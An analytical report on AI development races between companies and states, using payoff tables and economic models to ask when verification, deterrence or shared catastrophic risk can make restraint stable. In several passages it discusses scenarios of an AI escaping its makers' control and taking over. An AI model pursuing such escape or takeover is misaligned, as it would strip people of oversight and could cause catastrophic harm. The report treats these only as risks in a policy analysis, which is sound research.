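# Preemption races between AI developers, and whether verification can deter them

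## What a preemption race between AI developers is

A preemption race between AI developers is a contest in which each side speeds up, or moves against its rivals, mainly because it fears what will happen if someone else reaches a certain level of capability first. A developer is any company or state programme that builds frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. In the United States, the contenders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In China, they include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. The governments of both countries write the rules these companies work under, and have intelligence services and armed forces, which the companies lack.

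The race between companies is easier to document than the race between states. American officials do talk of a race between states, and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people in every kind of cognitive work. Yet Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubted that any state was in a full race, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, talent still moved between labs and countries, and many developers published their models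 for anyone to use. They also warned that a state that races because it expects its rival to race may cause the rival to do so.

### From a lead of months to a decisive advantage

Developers in a preemption race compete to reach a capability threshold, a level of AI capability that they expect will give the first to reach it a large advantage. The threshold they now talk about most is fully automated AI research. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement that the leading companies believe they are on the verge of reaching it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

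AI research is largely software work. People think of a change to a model or its training, write the code, run an experiment on a cluster of chips and decide what to try next. Once AI systems can do all of this, a developer can run many copies of them at once, and the better model that results does the next round of research faster. If this feedback is fast enough, it leads to what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Anthropic shows early signs of the feedback. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to AI itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November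 2026 that AI cannot yet build its own successor, but that "it may be capable of it in the near future," as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

A small calculation shows why this threshold worries people who are only months behind. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose a leader is six months, or 7 points, ahead when it automates its research, and its pace then triples (an invented figure, for illustration). Over the next six months the leader gains 21 points and the follower 7, so the gap grows from 7 points to 21, which is a year and a half of progress at the old pace. By then the follower has reached the level at which the leader automated its research. If the follower can also automate its research and triple its pace,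 the gap stays at 21 points. The follower is then still six months behind, because 21 points is six months of progress at the new pace.

It is unclear whether 21 points would be enough to matter. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. In the usual argument, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it, automated labour speeds up the economy and technology, and superiority in both becomes military superiority. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues fear that advanced AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that stops every missile. A company could in principle hold a decisive advantage too, though it would first have to hold it against its own government. Winning the market is a more immediate goal for companies.

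### What developers do when they fear coming second

A developer in this position can cut safety work by shortening tests or by moving staff and chips from safety research to capability research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls the commercial version of this a race to the bottom.

A developer can also deploy early, which means training or releasing a system sooner than it would without rivals. This is a separate choice from cutting safety work, because a developer might run every planned test and still launch before outside defences, laws or its own understanding of the system are ready.

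A developer can also try to stop its rival. Mild forms of this are already routine. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers to flag attempts to extract it, partly so that Chinese competitors cannot train on it, and the US government restricts chip exports. The severe forms, such as wrecking a training run through a cyberattack or striking a data centre with missiles, are options for states.

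Economists and military strategists use the word "preemption" for different acts. In economics, a firm preempts when it moves earlier than it otherwise would to take a position that only one firm can hold. For example, a supermarket chain might open a store in a small town before the town can support one, to keep competitors from opening there. In military strategy, a preemptive attack is a first strike against an enemy whose own attack seems imminent, as when Israel struck Egypt's air force in 1967. Strategists distinguish this from a preventive attack, in which the attacker faces no imminent threat but expects the balance of power to shift against it later, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

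Early deployment is preemption in the economists' sense. Sabotaging a rival's AI programme to keep it from reaching the threshold is preventive, even if it feels urgent, because the rival is still developing its AI and has not begun to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main risks of a race, and think it most plausible when the leader cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

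### Two games, and where verification comes in

Whether such a race can be stopped depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. The table below uses game theory to show this for two sides, A and B, which can be companies or states. The numbers come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to present the view of people who favour racing. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

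| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Both racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone.

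Now change a single number, the payoff to a side that races alone, from 4 to 2.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual restraint, because a side that raced while the other held back would get 2 instead of 3. A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. With these numbers, A does better by holding back only if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above two in three.

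Public statements don't make clear which game the developers are in. According to the employees' statement, every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, but that is true in both tables. A better test is whether a developer would stop if everyone else did. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) argues that a pause is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first and partly because AI has great benefits. The newsletter writer thezvi asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects that he would not. If thezvi is right, neither table describes Amodei's preferences about a full pause, since both assume that each side prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. They could still describe his preferences about a slower pace, which he has asked for.

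Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps a commitment. Monitoring, the continuing observation of that party, supplies the evidence. In an assurance game, good evidence may be enough to prevent a race, because a side that sees its rival holding back wants to hold back as well. In a prisoner's dilemma it is not enough, because a side that knows its rival is holding back gets its best outcome by racing, so someone must also penalize cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this enforcement and distinguish it from verification because it changes the payoffs, while verification only provides information.

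Deterrence means trying to keep a party from acting by threatening it with a loss greater than its gain. The best-known proposal for deterrence between states over AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals threaten to sabotage any project that makes a bid for dominance. A legislature can deter companies under its jurisdiction by threatening to fine them or bar a release, but no authority above the United States and China can do the same to them.

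### How large the leads are

The leading American companies are close together. The table shows each company's best score in Epoch AI's results up to mid-June 2026 and its gap to the top score, converted into time at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Model | Score | Gap in points | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.3 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 161.0 | 0.3 | about a week |
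| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 months |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta (xAI) | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 months |

These figures are rough. The uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Qwen3.7-Max overlap, and several of the companies have released newer models since. On 30 November 2026, WPXI reported Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. His estimate fits Epoch's numbers, though he had a reason to make the gaps sound small, because he was explaining why a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model was a real concession.

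First place also changes hands often. GPT-4 held it for about a year after March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed 17 times since then, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to Epoch figures in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* from mid-2026. These rankings only cover models that outsiders can test. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost a good part of a several-month lead as a result. A company can therefore be further ahead than it appears from its public models, and its rivals may not know.

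In an Epoch AI comparison whose newest models date from December 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 onward, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to this gap to account for models that American companies keep in-house. It also estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work, for example through distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. So a good part of the follower's speed comes from the leader. This affects catch-up time, the months a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped.

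Open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run them, are even closer. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. At the average pace, 8 points would take seven months, so any conversion from points to months, including the one in the table, can be off by nearly a factor of two. The gap also depends on which index is used. scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came third on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, a day after its announcement in July.

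### Doubts about the decisive advantage

All of this matters much less if the first developer to cross the threshold gains only a temporary edge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the fullest case that the edge may be temporary. They point out that an AI system strong enough to overwhelm a rival with today's AI may not overwhelm a rival whose AI is one step behind. That might require a lead of fifteen steps, which followers can prevent by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. In 2025, AI companies were generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to hold off the best-resourced states. A state that sees itself falling behind can also resort to sabotage. And an intelligence explosion might leave no human in control of the leading system, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

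Other doubts concern the step from clever software to physical power. Military strength still depends on building large numbers of weapons. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that forecasts of rapid transformation through automated research rarely analyse how hard the promised technologies are to make. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

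On the other side, Rendall and colleagues also report that more than half of the respondents to a 2023 survey of AI experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At that speed, a stolen model would soon be out of date. A thief would also lack the chips to run it at scale. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese labs. The 17 changes of lead show that no released model has yet locked in an advantage, but they all happened before anyone had fully automated AI research, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not regard their own points as conclusive either.

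This doubt changes the game's payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe. The game remains a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. They conclude that racing no longer dominates only after they also cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, on the ground that a decisive advantage is uncertain. Even then, racing never does worse than restraint. Both yield 3 against a rival that holds back, while against a rival that races, racing yields 1 and restraint 0. Any further doubt about the prize would push the lone racer's payoff below 3 and make this an assurance game.

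If arriving first is worth only a few months of extra sales, there is less reason to deploy early, sabotage a leader or accept intrusive inspection. These reasons do not disappear, because developers and governments act on what they believe the prize is worth, even if they are wrong. Rendall and colleagues observe that fear of a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis even if the fear were unjustified.

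## When restraint is in each developer's own interest

A developer that cares only about itself may still want to hold back if racing is dangerous enough. The payoff tables above combined the prize and the danger into a single number for each outcome. The following example, created for this report with invented numbers, separates them.

In this example, two equally capable sides, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. They can be companies or states. If both hold back, each gets 50. If either races, the first to finish gets 100 and the other gets nothing. A side that races alone always finishes first, and if both race, each has an even chance. Racing can also end in a catastrophe, in which case neither side gets a prize and each loses D. The probability of catastrophe is 0.2 if one side races and 0.3 if both do.

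A side that races alone wins 100 with probability 0.8 and loses D with probability 0.2, so it can expect 80 − 0.2D. Its rival can expect −0.2D, because it faces the same risk but cannot win. If both race, they avoid catastrophe with probability 0.7 and each side then wins half the time, so each can expect 35 − 0.3D.

If B holds back, A does better by racing when 80 − 0.2D is more than 50, or when D is below 150. If B races, A does better by racing when 35 − 0.3D is more than −0.2D, or when D is below 350. The same thresholds apply to B. The table gives each side's payoffs for one value of D in each of the three resulting ranges.

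| D | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 60 | −20 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 250 | 50 | 30 | −50 | −40 | Assurance game |
| 400 | 50 | 0 | −80 | −85 | Restraint dominates |

When D is below 150, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Between 150 and 350, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. At a D of 200, A should hold back if it puts that chance above 60%. The threshold falls to one in three at 250 and one in seven at 300. Above 350, each developer does better by holding back, even if its rival races.

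A smaller prize has the same effect as a larger danger. Suppose the advantage of arriving first is temporary, so that the winner gets 70 and the loser 30. The assurance game begins at a D of 30 instead of 150, and restraint is the dominant strategy above 110 instead of 350.

### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

The upper limit of 350 exists only because the second racer raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.3. If the probability stayed at 0.2, a side that was sure its rival would race could expect 40 − 0.2D from racing and −0.2D from holding back. It would face the same danger either way, so racing would be better by 40 and no value of D would make it hold back.

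Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium when D is above 150, because nothing has changed for a side whose rival holds back. A larger danger still makes restraint easier, since each side needs less confidence that the other will hold back. At a D of 250, A must think the chance that B will hold back is above two in three. At 1,000, the threshold is only about one in five, though it never reaches zero.

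*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, assumes that a second racer adds no danger. In its model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less weight to risk. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either speeds up, both countries suffer a loss c, which is no larger if both speed up.

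A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (winner's payoff − loser's payoff) > c.

If c is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium as well. For example, suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing, and the slower country still wins one time in five. Speeding up alone is then worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so mutual restraint is stable once c exceeds 30. In the formula from Abraham and colleagues, the cost only has to exceed the part of the first-mover advantage that a country would gain by speeding up, which is always less than half of the gap between winning and losing. This is a lower threshold than in their summary, where cooperation becomes stable when the perceived cost exceeds the first-mover advantage.

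*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy instructor, applies similar reasoning to companies as well as states. It compares the value of winning with the badness of "doom", a takeover by an AI whose goals its makers did not intend. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the probability of doom exceeds 10%. The threshold is 1% if doom is 99 times as bad, and 50% if doom is only as bad as winning is good.

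Mutual racing is an equilibrium in this model too, because the author assumes that only the first superintelligence matters. In a reply to a commenter, the author accepts that the result would change if the loser's AI could also cause doom. If the risk were high enough, each side would then prefer restraint whatever the other did.

Which assumption is better depends on the danger. If the first superintelligence would escape control and take over at once, a second project a few months behind adds little danger, except by pushing the first to skip more tests. But every additional careless developer adds to the danger that a model will help terrorists make a pathogen. Even in the pathogen case, with five American companies near the frontier, one company that holds back removes only a small part of the danger to itself, so it would need to fear a very large loss before it held back without the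 others.

Timing may also matter. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reads Abraham and colleagues as describing the choice developers face before a race begins, and argues that a shared risk no longer deters anyone once the race has begun.

### Whether a large prize implies a large danger

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, for states, the prize that supporters of racing tend to stress implies the danger that opponents tend to stress. They start from two assumptions that they attribute to supporters of an American race to superintelligence: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and put their own survival first. They ask what else would follow if these assumptions were true, without defending them.

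Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why a state might not benefit from racing to build superintelligence. First, a superintelligence that could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent would give the rival a reason to attack the project before it was finished. Second, the state could lose control of the system, and a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it. The system would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, but its makers are also most likely to lose control of it when its abilities grow fast. Third, even a state that avoided war and kept control of the system would have given a handful of people overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which Katzke and Futerman consider likely to be incompatible with liberal democracy.

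They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above one in nine.

The argument about concentrated power gives a state the weakest reason of the three to hold back. The people who decide whether to race may be the ones who would gain that power, and they may see it as part of the prize. The argument about losing control is stronger, but it shows only that the loss would be severe, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. A government could agree that losing control would ruin it and still race because it is almost certain this won't happen. In the invented example, if the probability of catastrophe with one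 racer were 0.02 instead of 0.2, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium only if D were above 2,400.

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a well-informed state races. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds one, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance. It would hold back if it became convinced that China's chance of building one was below 10%.

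### When one side is ahead

The models above mostly treat the two sides as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint on a moratorium on superintelligence, allow one of two states to be ahead. Each state either races or pauses. Their choices depend on four variables:

- the size of the lead;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
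- the cost of losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely;
- the uncertainty about how hard superintelligence is to build. The greater it is, the less a given lead decides who wins.

A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that wins after pausing has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are uncertain. The table applies their formulas to two states that are level.

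| Conditions | Mutual pause is an equilibrium if C is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything (W = 1), low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything (W = 1), uncertainty doubled | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, the states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. The upper threshold exists because a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of arriving first, in which case there is no catastrophe. Pausing therefore cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

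When one state is ahead, the two have different incentives. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C exceeds about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway and has little to gain from taking risks. The follower pauses too, but only if C exceeds about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of overtaking. Between these values, the leader pauses and the follower races, so a leader's willingness to slow down is a poor guide to what its rival will do.

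These thresholds are probably too low, because in the model a pause removes all danger of losing control and the state can still win afterwards. If some danger remained after a pause, C would have to be higher for pausing to be in the state's interest.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but it only weakly suggests that a moratorium is near. The outcome in the model depends on how the two governments weigh the danger against winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

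### When the two sides disagree

All three models of the race between states assume that both governments see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, as do Roussel and colleagues. The invented example, with its original probabilities, gives an idea of what would happen if the governments' beliefs differed.

One developer with a low estimate of D is enough to prevent mutual restraint. Suppose A estimates D at 250 and B estimates it at 100. B races whatever A does. A would hold back if B did, but if it knows B will race, it races too, because at 250 it would rather race than let B win. If A estimates D at 400 instead, it holds back and B races unopposed.

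The two sides can also agree about the danger but misjudge each other's view of it. If both put D at 250 but each believes the other puts it at 100, each expects the other to race, so both race. Abraham and colleagues therefore want countries to base coordination on common knowledge of the risks, which requires each government to be worried about them and to know that the other is too.

A side that values winning far more than its rival does causes the same problem as a sceptic. If winning is worth 200 to B and nothing else changes, B's limits rise from 150 and 350 to 550 and 700. At a D of 250, A would hold back if B did, but B races regardless, so A races too. If D is below about 67, B prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so it has no reason to sign a treaty that stops both. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this preference "Deadlock" and finds it when danger is low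 and one side is the favourite to win.

Companies show signs of such differences. According to the same post, Amodei and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, have each put the probability of doom at 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have criticised giving such numbers, though both say the probability is not zero. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes at exactly 10%, so small disagreements could put these companies on opposite sides of that threshold. A commenter on the post adds that the people in charge may value winning more than a company or country would, because a superintelligence might save them from ageing and death.

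For states, the evidence is mixed. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A government that does so has little reason to race, because it sees neither the benefits nor the danger. A government is most likely to start a race if it believes superintelligence would bring dominance and be easy to control. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about spreading their use. If so, China may place less value on building superintelligence first, and the United States may be harder to persuade to hold back.

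### What verification has to do in each game

In an assurance game, verification has to convince each developer that the other is likely enough to hold back. In the original example with D at 250, A holds back if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will too. If inspections raise A's estimate from one in five to one in two, A switches from racing to holding back, even though the inspectors might have missed something and nobody has threatened B with a penalty. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification between states could work even if it were far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. They also think it would need little enforcement.

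How good the inspections must be depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If it adds none, A needs a confidence of two in three at the same D, so an estimate of one in two is no longer enough. Each side also has to believe that the other is reassured. Secret intelligence can convince the American government that China has stopped, but it gives the Chinese government no reason to think the Americans are convinced. Inspections that both governments have agreed to can give it that reason.

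In a prisoner's dilemma, verification has to help deter cheating. At a D of 100, a side that knows its rival is holding back gets 60 by racing and 50 by holding back. An expected penalty of more than 10 for racing then makes holding back the better choice, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. If the rival is racing, though, racing remains the better choice until the expected penalty exceeds 25. An expected penalty between 10 and 25 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back only if the other does. Inspectors then have to reassure each side that its rival is holding back, as well as deter cheating.

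Rival states have no authority above them to impose such a penalty, but they can threaten each other with a return to racing. Abraham and colleagues show how this can work in another version of their model, in which countries choose their pace each round until AGI arrives. Both hold back unless one speeds up, and then both race in every remaining round.

This example uses the earlier case, in which speeding up alone was worth 30, and ignores what the countries earn before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, a cheat's head start is worth only 3, because its rival responds in the next round, so mutual restraint is stable once c exceeds 3. If the chance is 50%, c must exceed 15, and if AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, c must exceed 30 again. The threat of a response works only if each side quickly notices when the other speeds up, and it works best while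 AGI is still far off.

In the model, a country that earns more before AGI arrives by developing at the normal pace has an extra reason to hold back. A company probably has the opposite incentive, because a better AI system brings in customers at once.

Repeated play does not encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeated play makes competition and instability worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

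Verification is least needed when restraint dominates, since each developer is then better off holding back whatever the other does. It also cannot settle a disagreement about the danger. If B races because it doubts that racing is dangerous, inspectors can confirm that A has stopped training, but this will not persuade B to stop. B would need either evidence of the danger, such as safety test results, or the prospect of a penalty large enough to make it stop despite its doubts.

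## Why developers deploy early once a race is under way

In the games so far, each side made a single choice, to race or to hold back. A developer whose rivals are already racing must instead decide whether to deploy its system now or spend more time making it safe. Economists studied similar decisions long before AI, for firms choosing when to launch a product or start a research project.

### How a rival destroys the value of waiting

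A firm that can choose when to launch a product, but cannot undo the launch, often gains by waiting. The market may grow or collapse, and a firm that waits finds out which before it spends its money. Economists call this gain the option value of delay, and a firm loses it if a rival takes the market first. When two firms compete, each wants to launch just before the other, which moves the launch earlier until it is barely profitable.

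*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that when two firms compete, the threat of preemption leaves the first adopter no better off than the second. If going first were more profitable at the date one firm planned to adopt, the other would have moved slightly earlier.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) adds uncertainty. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start research towards the same patent. The value of the patent rises and falls at random. Research succeeds at an unpredictable time, so the firm that starts second can still win.

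The table applies Weeds's formulas to an invented case. Research costs 10 and takes five years on average to succeed. The interest rate is 5%, and the patent's value has no trend but a volatility of 20% a year.

| Firm | Patent value at which it starts research |
|---|---|
| A firm with no rival | 23.3 |
| The first of two rivals | 13.1 |
| The second of two rivals | 29.8 |

The firm with no rival waits until its research project is worth 18.6, nearly twice the cost. The first of two rivals starts when its project is worth only 10.1, so the fear of coming second removes almost all the gain from waiting.

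Rivalry can also lead firms to wait. Weeds finds cases in which both firms wait even longer than a firm with no rival would, and then start together. Each holds back because it knows that starting would prompt the other to start soon afterwards. This can happen only if starting first is never worth more than waiting for the joint start, and the numbers in the table don't meet that condition. Even when the condition is met, an early race is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Tirole likewise found that both firms may adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough.

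A follower might also give up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can keep rivals out of a race if a firm that is behind cannot leapfrog the leader. The lead among frontier AI models changes hands often, so leapfrogging is clearly possible and followers have reason to keep going.

### What Tan's model adds

In an ordinary patent race, a firm that fails loses its own money. Tan studies a race in which the loser also suffers if the winner's technology fails. His two players are states, and he has the United States and China in mind, but the same algebra could describe two companies. It uses five quantities:

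- V, the value of AGI if it is safe;
- I, the cost of deploying it;
- p, the probability that it is safe;
- S, the share of V that goes to the follower, which Tan expects to be close to zero;
- D, the loss that each side suffers if it is not safe.

The leader is whoever deploys first. Its expected payoff is

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I.

The follower does not pay I, but it bears the same expected loss from a catastrophe:

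SpV − (1 − p)D.

A developer prefers to lead if the payoff from leading is larger than the payoff from following. The term (1 − p)D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The developer therefore deploys once V exceeds the deployment threshold, I/((1 − 2S)p).

Two other thresholds show how early that is. The first is the leader's break-even point, where its own payoff is zero. The second is the social threshold, where the two sides' payoffs add up to zero. S cancels out of that sum because it only moves value from one side to the other, while D counts twice because both sides suffer the loss. The table uses I = 10, p = 0.8 and S = 0.

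| Threshold | Formula | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | I/((1 − 2S)p) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Break-even | (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p) | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Social | (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p | 62.5 | 512.5 |

A catastrophe ten times as bad raises the break-even threshold sevenfold and the social threshold eightfold, but leaves the deployment threshold where it was.

Tan calls the gap between the deployment and break-even thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose D is 100 and V is 30. The leader can expect 24 − 20 − 10 = −6, so it would be better off if nobody deployed. But the follower can expect −20, so each side still prefers to lead. If D is 1,000, the leader can expect −186 and the follower −200, so leading is still better by 14. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan describes Washington and Beijing as already in this position, where each understands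 that the technology is unsafe but is more afraid that the other will get it first.

The condition that Tan prints for the existence of the suicide region contains a slip. It includes V, although neither threshold depends on V. Comparing the two thresholds gives

D > SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − p)),

provided S is below one half. If the follower gets nothing, any positive D is enough. If it gets a fifth of the value, D must exceed about 17 in this example.

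Between the break-even and social thresholds, the leader gains but the two developers together lose. When V is 50 and D is 100, the leader's expected payoff is 10 and the follower's is −20. The true social threshold is even higher, because Tan's sum includes only the two developers, and a global catastrophe would harm everyone else too.

Like Weeds, Tan describes V as moving at random, but he compares the payoffs at a single moment and leaves the option value of waiting to future research. His deployment threshold therefore shows when a developer would rather lead than follow, which is not always the best time to deploy. The threshold also depends on which costs count toward I. A developer that is ready to deploy has already spent most of what the system cost. If only 1 of the 10 remains to be spent, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 1.25.

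As evidence for the model, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning of existential risk. This is weak evidence, because governments that did not believe the warnings would have done the same.

### Why the most worried developer may be the most eager

So far, both developers have been equally likely to build a safe system. Tan also considers a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. With S at zero, leading is then better than following by

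p(own) × V − I + D × (p(own) − p(rival)).

The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the value this developer expects from averting a catastrophe by keeping its rival from deploying first.

Suppose a developer puts its own chance of safety at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.75. If D is 100, the premium is 5, and the deployment threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 1,000, the premium is 50, and the threshold falls below zero. The developer would then deploy a system that was worth nothing to it and had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, to keep its rival from deploying one with a 25% chance.

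The more a developer fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to deploy first, as long as it thinks it is the safer of the two. Both developers can believe this at once, although at most one can be right. Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when several parties can each act alone, the one most optimistic about acting is likely to go ahead.

Tan sees the saviour premium in statements by the heads of AI companies. By his account, Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented xAI, with its "maximum truth-seeking AI", as a correction to OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman has described AGI led by the democratic United States as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

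Musk's reason fits the formula best. Amodei's reason requires Anthropic to stay near the front, but a close second might have enough leverage. Altman's reason is about who would control a system that works, so it makes losing the race worse but doesn't address the difference in safety. All three companies also have commercial reasons to compete, so we can't tell from these statements how large the premium is or whether it changes anyone's decisions.

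The formula also covers a developer that thinks it is less safe than its rival, a case Tan does not explore. A developer that puts its own chance of safety at 0.75 and its rival's at 0.80 has a negative premium. Its deployment threshold is 20 if D is 100 and 80 if D is 1,000. The size of the catastrophe, D, therefore cancels out only if the two sides are equally safe. Otherwise, a larger D makes a developer more eager to deploy if it thinks it is safer than its rival, and more cautious if it thinks it is less safe.

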